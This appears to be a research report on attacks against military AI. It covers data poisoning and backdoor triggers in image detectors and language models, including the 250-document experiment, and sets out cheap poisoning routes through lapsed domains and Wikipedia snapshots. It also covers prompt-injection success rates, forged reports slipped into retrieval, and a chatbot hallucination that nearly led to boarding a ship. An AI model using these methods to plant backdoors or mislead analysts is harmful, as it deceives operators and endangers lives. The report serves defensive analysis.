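The simple linear detector, which adds up weighted pixel values and reports a launcher when the total is above zero, helps explain why so few pictures can be enough. Give it one extra input t, which is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not, with a weight v that starts at zero. The detector converts its score s into a probability that the picture shows a launcher, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each time it trains on a picture with the label "lorry", it changes v by

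Δv = −η · σ(s) · t

where η is the size of the training step, say 0.1. In a clean picture t is 0, so Δv is 0 and v stays where it is. A launcher that scores +1.5 has a σ(s) of about 0.82, so the first poisoned picture lowers v by 0.082. After about 23 poisoned pictures v reaches −1.5, and the square cancels everything else that marks the vehicle as a launcher. The answer is 23 whether the training set also holds a thousand clean pictures or a million.

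This calculation assumes that the other weights stay fixed. In a real network, different features share weights, so training on clean data can partly overwrite the association.

### What attackers want and what access they need

The access that a poisoner needs depends on the aim.

| Aim | What the attacker has to reach before or during training | What they have to do later | Chance that ordinary tests reveal it |
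|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Enough records to lower overall accuracy | Nothing | High |
| Targeted error | Records that resemble the chosen target | Nothing | Low, unless the tests cover that target |
| Backdoor | A few records, or the weights or training code | Present the trigger | Very low |

Degrading a model's overall performance takes the least skill, but a detector that fails its acceptance tests is never installed on a drone, so the attacker may at best delay the programme. Targeted errors are more useful to the attacker. Hershkovitz gives the example of a face-recognition system at a secure site. An attacker subtly alters the training photographs of one insider, and the system later fails to recognise him. An attacker can also target a whole subgroup, such as one class of ship, without changing the average score.

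Backdoors require the most from the attacker but are also the hardest to notice. Hershkovitz reports that successful ones often work on more than 90% of inputs that contain the trigger, while accuracy on clean inputs stays within about 1% of normal. The trigger also lets the attacker choose when the model fails, whereas a targeted error starts on the day the model enters service, which gives the defender time to notice it.

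### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they are typically trained on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random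 into each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

The researchers made each poisoned document from up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

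The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest did not protect it from the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which they varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean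 data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

None of these behaviours is a military error. A staff officer whose summary turned to gibberish would notice at once, although losing the tool mid-battle could still do harm. A subtler backdoor, such as one that leaves a certain unit out of every summary, might need many more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number required grows with the complexity of the behaviour. They also tested models of no more than 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

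The experiment also did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the several further rounds of training that developers give a model before release, and this gap matters more for armed forces. When Souly and colleagues continued training the English-to-German model on only clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Hershkovitz nevertheless cites their paper for the claim that a few hundred samples can plant backdoors that persist through fine-tuning. Some earlier experiments suggest this, but Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

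### Supply routes into military models

The cheapest way to poison training data is through public datasets. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker can buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and put new pictures at the old addresses without changing the list. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of such a dataset, according to Hershkovitz. Wikipedia is also vulnerable because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. Someone who edits an article just before a snapshot gets the text into the permanent copy even if a volunteer removes it an hour later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. The 0.27% figure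 is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

Pretrained models are a second route for backdoors. Few military developers train a large network from scratch. Most download one and fine-tune it on their own data, and they may inherit any backdoor inserted by its maker or by someone who tampered with the download. Attackers can also upload a model under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. Developers usually receive only the weights, not the training data, so they cannot inspect the records that introduced a backdoor.

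Software libraries pose a related problem, because a corrupted preprocessing script could add the yellow squares after developers have checked the pictures. Lohn (2021) warned in *Poison in the Well* that machine learning owes much of its rapid progress to shared data, models and code, and that trusting these resources is a security weakness.

Developers also often hire outsiders to label the data. A survey of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found suspicious or unreliable answers in 25–35% of responses. Hershkovitz infers that a coordinated 3–5% of labellers could systematically change a model's behaviour. The survey covered careless work on questionnaires, so it shows how much bad work gets through on such marketplaces but not how well a deliberate attack would work. Cleared staff who label classified imagery are a smaller and better-vetted group, but each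 may handle a larger share of the data.

Data collected in the field is a poisoning route peculiar to the military. When a force retrains its detector on pictures taken over enemy territory, the enemy can arrange what those pictures show. The enemy cannot change the labels, which the force's own analysts supply, but the attack can work even when the labels are correct. For example, the enemy could paint yellow squares on its lorries for a year, while analysts correctly label them "lorry", and then paint the same squares on its launchers so that the detector mistakes them for lorries. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label is correct.

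Poisoning the detector with marked lorries would be much harder than bribing a labeller. In the linear detector, a lorry that scores −3 has a σ(s) of only about 0.05, so each picture of a marked lorry barely moves v. Lowering v to −1.5 would take about 700 pictures, compared with 23 false labels. An army might well photograph 700 marked lorries in a year of war, but its analysts might become suspicious of the squares. The attack remains theoretical, with no documented case.

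Some forces may also let vehicles learn from their own sensors and send updates to a central model, a method called federated learning. An enemy who captured one of those vehicles could send corrupted updates, and the central server would never receive the data used to produce them.

### The documented cases

Two of the four cases that Hershkovitz presents as real-world data poisoning are research demonstrations. One is the work on web addresses and Wikipedia. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used these methods, IEEE Spectrum reported, and one of them, Florian Tramèr, suggested that the incentive was still too small. The other is a 2018 experiment on software that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Calculated changes to the training data shifted the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, but no patient received those doses.

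The third case did happen. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist abuse. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability but never described the vulnerability, so it is hard to say how much of the abuse Tay had learned from users. In any case, few armies would let the public retrain a model in use.

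The Pravda network is the most relevant case because its operators appear to serve a state. In early 2025 it had about 150 websites republishing Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced the operation to an IT company in Crimea.

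Hershkovitz writes that the Russia-linked Pravda network has successfully poisoned AI training data. For that to be true, developers must have collected the network's pages, training on them must have changed a model's weights, and the change must show in the model's answers. The evidence for the first step is good. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles citing the network's sites, and Hershkovitz counts over 1,900 such links in 44 languages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of them.

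Evidence conflicts on how much the Pravda network affects chatbots' answers. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network*, by a Finnish company that worked with DFRLab, claims that the operation succeeds in polluting language models. According to ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, some audits found chatbots repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, but ISD's own study found that popular models rarely cite the network's links. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin narratives, sent from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to UTS (2025), an Australian university. Alyukov and colleagues say chatbots find the propaganda because reliable outlets have written little on some questions.

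Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a Pravda link in an answer may have nothing to do with training. In that case the corruption would be in a live source, which calls for different defences. Repeating the same questions with web search switched off would come closer to isolating the effect of training.

There is better evidence of intent. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a Bloomberg report on leaked Russian plans, describes a project with about 200,000 web pages for Germany. The planners hoped to train six AI platforms on these pages. Such a campaign could bias the answers an AI platform gives an analyst about the war in Ukraine. But it involves no trigger, and no one has tied it to an error in a military model.

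### Keeping poisoned data out

A provenance record lists where each item came from, who handled it and what they changed. It can include a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the compilers of an image list had stored a hash for every picture, a user would know to reject any picture that somebody had since replaced. A hash can't help if the item was false when the compilers first recorded it. The contractor's employee would have signed for the pictures with her yellow squares as she did for any others. The record would still help afterwards by showing which other pictures she had handled.

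Filters flag items that stand out, such as a picture whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours, so they catch careless label changes with little effort. Clean-label attacks are much harder to filter, since each item looks normal and has the right label. Hershkovitz says that detectors often find well under half of the poisoned items when these make up less than 1% of the data, and that many do little better than chance. His evidence comes mainly from a study of code-writing models, so the figures may not hold for imagery.

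Because the number of poisoned documents needed in Souly and colleagues' experiment did not grow with the training set, even an imperfect filter could stop an attack. If it caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, a number that failed in the experiment. The largest training set would hold about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones, so a filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000. Developers couldn't realistically read that many, but they could discard everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of their data. An attacker who expected this would plant more poisoned documents or make them harder to detect. The experiment's random gibberish would be easy to filter, while a text designed to make a model overlook a regiment could read like ordinary prose.

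Developers can also limit the influence of any one record by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and using the answer that gets the most votes from the models. Each poisoned record affects only one model, so n of them can change at most n votes, and they cannot overturn an answer that leads by more than 2n votes. This guarantee requires many models, each trained on little data, which may be practical for a small detector but hardly for a large language model.

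### Searching a finished model for a trigger

If the training data is unavailable, the buyer has to examine the model. One method, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label y the examiner looks for a pattern p, and a mask m that determines which pixels it covers, that turn almost any picture into a y. They minimise the average of

L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p, w), y) + λ·|m|

over many pictures x, where |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets how heavily size counts. Turning any picture into a "launcher" might take a patch of 400 pixels. If 12 pixels are enough to turn any picture into a "lorry", somebody has probably planted a shortcut.

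The search takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. A trigger spread thinly across the picture, or one that consists of a particular kind of light, might not produce an unusually small mask. Searching for triggers in text is even harder, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁶ five-token triggers, and the examiner also has to guess what the backdoor does.

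Other methods look inside the network for parts that stay inactive on clean data, or check inputs as they arrive. STRIP, for example, blends each new picture with others and checks whether the label changes. An ordinary picture soon gets a different label, but one with a strong trigger keeps the same label however much it is altered.

None of these methods can certify that a model is clean. If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures of launchers, its owners can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar pictures is below 0.03%. That bound doesn't apply to launchers with yellow squares if the test set contains none, and the attacker will have chosen a trigger that testers are unlikely to include. More tests of the same kind only lower the bound for similar pictures. A search that finds no trigger is somewhat more informative, because it makes triggers of the kind it looked for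 less likely.

Owners who find a backdoor can remove the parts of the network that seem to produce it or try to make the model unlearn the poisoned examples. Hershkovitz regards both as stopgaps and considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. The owners then need a copy of the data from before the tampering and have to know when the tampering took place, which is a good reason to keep dated provenance records. A ministry that bought its language model from a company cannot retrain it and has to ask the supplier to do so.

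### Classified data and closed networks

Armed forces can reasonably answer much of this. They train sensor models on classified imagery that outsiders can't edit, have cleared staff label it, and run the finished model on a network with no internet connection. An enemy can't add a file to that collection by buying an old web domain.

The reply is strongest for a detector that a force trains from scratch on its own radar data, where the remaining threats are insiders and scenes staged by the enemy. It is weaker when developers start from a network pretrained on public photographs, and it addresses little of the risk to language models, because their makers train them on huge amounts of public text. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models. Such a model can be poisoned years before it reaches the closed network, and isolating it there does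 not undo the poisoning.

A closed network doesn't keep out the trigger either, because drones still film the enemy's vehicles and analysts still load captured documents and foreign news into the system. Isolation does prevent the attacker from querying the model to check that the backdoor survived.

That uncertainty may be the best protection armed forces have against poisoned public data. Someone who plants documents on the web today has to guess which company's model a ministry will buy, whether the company's filters will remove the documents, whether further training will erase the effect, and what labels or tasks the ministry will add. A crude backdoor that produces gibberish depends on few of these guesses, but one that makes a particular army's detector classify a launcher as a lorry depends on many, so an attacker with that aim would do better to recruit someone at the contractor.

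### Comparison with the sabotage of supplies

Armies have long worried about saboteurs in their supply chains, and much of what they know still applies. Like someone who poisons training data, a worker who spoils fuses in a shell factory exploits the trust between a buyer and a supplier. The buyer can vet the workers, record who made each batch, and keep a second supplier. Even the suspicion of sabotage can do harm, because soldiers stop trusting shells that work.

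Conventional sabotage can also be delayed. Hezbollah members carried booby-trapped pagers, some for months, before Israel detonated them in September 2024. But a technician could in principle have found the explosive by taking a pager apart and comparing it with the design. A backdoor is spread over weights that no one designed individually, so an examiner has nothing to compare them with unless a trusted earlier copy exists.

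Sampling also doesn't work for models. If 1% of a shipment of shells is faulty, an inspector who fires 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one dud. Copies of a model are identical, so examining 300 of them reveals no more than examining one.

A backdoor affects every copy of a model at once, whereas a bad batch of fuses weakens only some guns. If every drone in a fleet runs the same detector, a yellow square that triggers the backdoor hides a launcher from all of them, and sending a second drone to check doesn't help. The force would need a different model or a person to check the images. Uniformity helps the defender only after someone discovers the backdoor, when one corrected file can replace every faulty copy, provided the drones can receive it.

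## Attacks on the language models that assist analysts and commanders

An attacker can avoid the guesswork of poisoning a language model's training data by targeting the model after it has been trained. Staff give the model new material every day, and the attacker can write some of it.

### From a question to a recommendation

A language model's training data stops at some date. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) points out that training takes months, so many models are out of date on current events. A decision-support system therefore looks up recent reports and gives them to the model along with the user's question. For example, if an intelligence officer asks where anyone has seen mobile launchers this week, the system might search 40,000 reports for the relevant ones.

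The first step is retrieval. A smaller model has already turned each report into a vector d, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It turns the question into a vector q in the same way, and the system scores each report by

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The system pastes the highest-scoring reports, say ten, into the language model's input. The score measures how similar the texts are in subject and wording, not whether a report is true or who wrote it.

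The language model then summarises the ten reports. In a targeting system, the model or other software also ranks possible targets and recommends what to do about them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a system that combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social-media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, which a commander and a military lawyer then weigh. Nobody involved in such a process is likely to read the other 39,990 reports.

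### What armed forces use in 2026

The best-documented systems are American. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly includes Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Palantir also sells MetaConstellation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that it draws on satellites, radar, ships' transponders and social-media posts, and answers questions in plain English. Their description relies on Palantir's own account, and they complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

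GenAI.mil offers general-purpose AI tools to Pentagon staff. The department has said that more than 1.3 million people used it within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for giving all three million personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to the accompanying memo, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The suppliers include SpaceXAI, which reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which followed in May, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company.

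The strategy sets a goal but does not establish which models now run on which classified networks, or what they may do there. The rules also have gaps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, because these formally leave the decision to a person.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In the officer's system, the single stream of text that the language model receives begins with the developer's rules, followed by her question and the ten reports. The model computes the probability of each next token from everything before it:

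p(next token | rules, question, reports)

Markers in a language model's input separate its rules from the reports it analyzes, and developers train the model to follow the rules and treat the reports only as information. But this preference is a learned pattern in the model's weights, which attackers can exploit through prompt injection. The model will usually ignore an instruction planted in a captured document, but it may comply, and nothing in its design prevents this.

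Databases once seemed to have the same problem. A website might paste whatever a visitor typed into the "surname" box straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database reveal or delete records. Programmers can prevent this completely by first sending a command with a gap where the name belongs. The database parses that command before it receives the name, which it can then look up or store but never execute.

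Language models process rules and reports by the same calculation, with no step that separates the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasted this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). It warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should limit the damage a misled model can do.

Splitting the work between two models can limit the damage. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second extracts facts from untrusted documents but cannot take any action. The system completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This design could stop a planted report from making the software send files to the enemy. But it can't guarantee an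 honest summary, because the second model still has to process the report, so an enemy could still mislead an intelligence staff.

### Measured success rates

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents, which are models that can act through other software. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, but attackers can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

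Anthropic published similar figures for one of its own models in *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would be about 99%. The gap suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts help less than the single-attempt rate implies.

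The success of an attack also depends on the task. *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that all 200 attempts against the next version failed in a restricted programming task. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. A ministry therefore learns little about its own system from a supplier's single headline rate.

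Published defences have done badly against attackers who study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 defences. Attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences in the original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

None of these tests involved a military system. The attackers could also see whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one. Someone who leaves a document for a closed network to pick up usually can't, so their success rate should be lower, perhaps by a lot. But a former senior US official told CNN, in a remark quoted by Hindustan Times, that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, an enemy could first test its wording on the commercial version, though it might not work on the internal one.

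### False reports that contain no instructions

An attacker can also corrupt the material a model uses, which requires access only to something the system collects, not to the model itself. A model that accurately summarises a forged report is working properly, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch the forgery because the report contains none.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of up to millions of texts, and the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance. The system also retrieved only five texts per question, so all five could be false. A military system that retrieved fifty reports would be harder to attack this way. But an enemy can guess many of the questions, such as where its launchers are.

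Homeland Security Newswire argues that a decision-support system becomes more useful but also more exposed to attack as it takes in more data. Posting false information on social media takes far less equipment and skill than forging a radar return, yet a system that mixes the two may present them as equally reliable evidence. Live web search adds another vulnerability because a model can retrieve pages from a propaganda operation, such as the Pravda network, on the day they appear.

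Old data can do similar harm. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. Nobody has independently confirmed these reports, which describe a failure rather than an attack. If they are right, an enemy who could delay map updates might cause the same failure without forging any data.

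A forgery may help the forger even when the staff discover it. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). If a staff stops trusting social media altogether, it also loses the real sightings that civilians post there.

### How one false report reaches a commander's map

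Suppose the enemy wants to move launchers out through the south while the officer's side looks north. An enemy operator posts on a local social-media account that launchers have passed through a northern village, then repeats the story in different words from two other accounts. Collection software stores all three posts. Because they mention launchers, a place and a day, they closely match the officer's question. A genuine intercept about "the heavy vehicles" in the south matches less well and ranks eleventh, so the system, which retrieves only ten reports, leaves it out.

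The model's summary, that several sources place launchers in the north, fairly reflects its input. The ranking software then estimates how likely this is. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that launchers are in the village, and treats each report as three times as likely to appear if they are there as if they aren't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If one author wrote all three, they should count as a single report, which would raise the odds only to 1:3, or 25%. The software cannot make that correction unless someone has recorded that the same author is behind all three accounts.

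The village now appears on the commander's map as a probable launcher site, with a recommendation to send two drones. The commander agrees because the move takes few resources, and the drones leave the south.

The next day, the system retrieves the three posts along with its own summary, which the staff have filed as a report, so an official document now seems to confirm the posts. Intelligence services knew this problem as circular reporting long before they had language models. They deal with it by tracing each claim to its origin, but this takes time, and the force bought the software to save time.

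### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

The story of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). CNN reported that the false report of nuclear components on board circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Homeland Security Newswire gave the ship's destination as Iran, but other outlets' summaries of CNN's story do not name one.

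The mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the error, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

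Accounts differ on how classified intercepts were combined with public information. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed both to the chatbot, while in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the chatbot combined them. In the second account, the system may have retrieved the material itself, rather than a person choosing what it saw, which would give anyone able to plant public information a way to attack it.

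On the public evidence, this was an error, not an attack. None of these outlets reports enemy interference, and CNN's sources speak of "hallucinations", which are confident outputs with no basis in fact. Nobody has published the chatbot's input or identified the tool or the real cargo. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a planted document, but they have no reason to assume there was one. The three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate.

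The case is still relevant to attacks because a planted manifest could have followed the same path. The second use of AI probably made matters worse, because once the chatbot's guess was in the standard format, it looked to readers like any other intelligence report.

### The human who decides

The ship case partly supports the argument that these systems only advise and a person makes the decision, since officials did stop the operation. But an analyst had already passed the false claim on, and armed personnel were preparing to board. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached them. One near miss also cannot show how often human review works, because errors that reviewers catch early rarely make the news, and errors that nobody catches may never be discovered.

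Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape a decision before a human takes part in it. One of their concerns is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They give no measurements of this bias, but experimenters have studied it for decades.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% followed the recommendation, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

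Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools too readily, according to Outlook India. Experience may help less than this implies. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. Familiarity with AI may be more useful. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft with the help of AI or human advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

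In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated landing approaches under time pressure while ice formed on the aircraft. Pilots performed better with an accurate decision aid than with no aid, but worse with an inaccurate one. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended actions instead of describing the state of the aircraft. This suggests that a false report does more damage when presented as a ranked recommendation than as a summary with its sources attached. The experiment did not compare hurried pilots with unhurried ones, so it does not show how much time pressure contributed to the harm.

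People have even less time in combat. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The Patriot used no language model, but a commander with a minute to consider a model's recommendation will find it just as hard to question.

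Reviewers also need evidence to check a model's output against. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data* that a person can check whether a model has correctly labeled an object as a tank by looking at the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a model's plan will work or whether its assessment of enemy intentions is right. People then tend to judge the output by how well it fits their experience. An attacker can exploit this by planting reports that confirm what the staff already expect.

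Staff numbers also affect how much anyone can check. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University study, which found that 20 people using AI in a US Army corps could do fire-support work that had taken far more people during the Iraq War. Some of the people no longer needed would once have read the original reports. A commander could assign a few of them to trace the sources behind each recommendation, though this would undo part of the reduction in staff.

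## How far cybersecurity practice extends to models

A staff that found panels or planted reports misleading its software would probably call the office that maintains it. That office already has a routine for handling weaknesses, with numbered records, severity scores and deadlines. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues asked in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020) what would happen if flaws in models went through the same routine. The answer depends on which steps rely on features of ordinary software that models lack.

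### An ordinary flaw, from discovery to repair

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, is a typical software vulnerability. One computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for the same text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message. Someone who sent one character and claimed to have sent 64,000 received the character plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

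A Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found and reported the flaw in 2014. It received the identifier CVE-2014-0160 from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known flaws, so that everyone could refer to it by the same name. It later scored 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps organisations decide what to repair first. OpenSSL's programmers added a check that discards messages with a false length. To verify the repair, an administrator could send such a message and check for a reply.

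### The launcher detector in the same routine

Searching for another software bug like Heartbleed may take months and turn up nothing, but anyone with a detector's weights can nearly always use the gradient method to produce an adversarial example within minutes. The detector's owner therefore learns little from one more example, and more from finding out how large the alteration has to be and how often it works in the field.

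It can also be hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses defeat a face-recognition system, who may be attacking the system or just keeping the sun out of their eyes. American anti-hacking law has a similar difficulty. Much of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if someone gains unauthorised access to a computer, and a launcher crew that bolts panels to a cab does not access one. Amending the law would not deter a foreign army, and Musser and colleagues advised against it because a ban on "AI hacking" could easily cover innocent conduct and other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks.

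The finder of a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing. If a model's maker cannot remove a weakness, publishing it mostly helps attackers, while withholding it leaves other users exposed. Allied forces that fine-tune the same public model may share its weaknesses without knowing it. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that organisations had no trusted forum for sharing information about attacks on their models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents in 2024.

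A CVE identifier normally refers to particular products and versions, which works for a weakness in one company's AI system. In 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data from a user's files through prompt injection. The identifier, CVE-2025-32711, covered only that route, which Microsoft closed. The language model's tendency to follow planted instructions remained. An adversarial pattern that transfers between detectors from several suppliers is harder to record, because no single product contains the fault. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, issued one notice for all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method. The notice was accurate, but it covered nearly every classifier in use, so administrators could do little with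 it.

The severity score is a calculation, so it is possible to try it on the launcher's panels. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of CVSS adds two numbers and rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the loss is high and 0 if there is none. The panels cause a high loss of integrity only, so the impact is about 3.6. PR and UI are both 0.85, because the attacker needs neither an account nor a mistake by a user.

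The other two values are guesswork. AV is 0.2 if the attacker has to handle the equipment and 0.85 if they can attack over the internet, and the launcher crew does neither. AC is 0.77 if the attack works reliably and 0.44 if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as light and viewing angle. The panels score 4.2 with the lower values and 7.5 with the higher ones. A busy office might leave a medium-severity 4.2 unfixed for months, while 7.5 is the score Heartbleed received. The formula also leaves out how often the detector misses a launcher with panels, which is the figure a commander would most want.

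### Repairs that change everything else

OpenSSL's extra check made no difference to honest users, but retraining a detector on pictures of the panels changes its weights throughout, and so may change its answers on unrelated pictures. If the old detector is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one on 9,550, the new one might have corrected 250 errors and made 200 new ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the new errors negative flips and propose training methods that reduce them. A unit that had learned when to trust the old detector would have to learn when to trust the new one.

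A model can depend on an unsafe component even when a safer one exists. According to Musser and colleagues, most machine-learning libraries process images by default with functions that are open to evasion attacks. Developers can easily choose safer functions at the start, but if they switch after training, the model receives slightly different images from the ones it learned on and needs substantial retraining.

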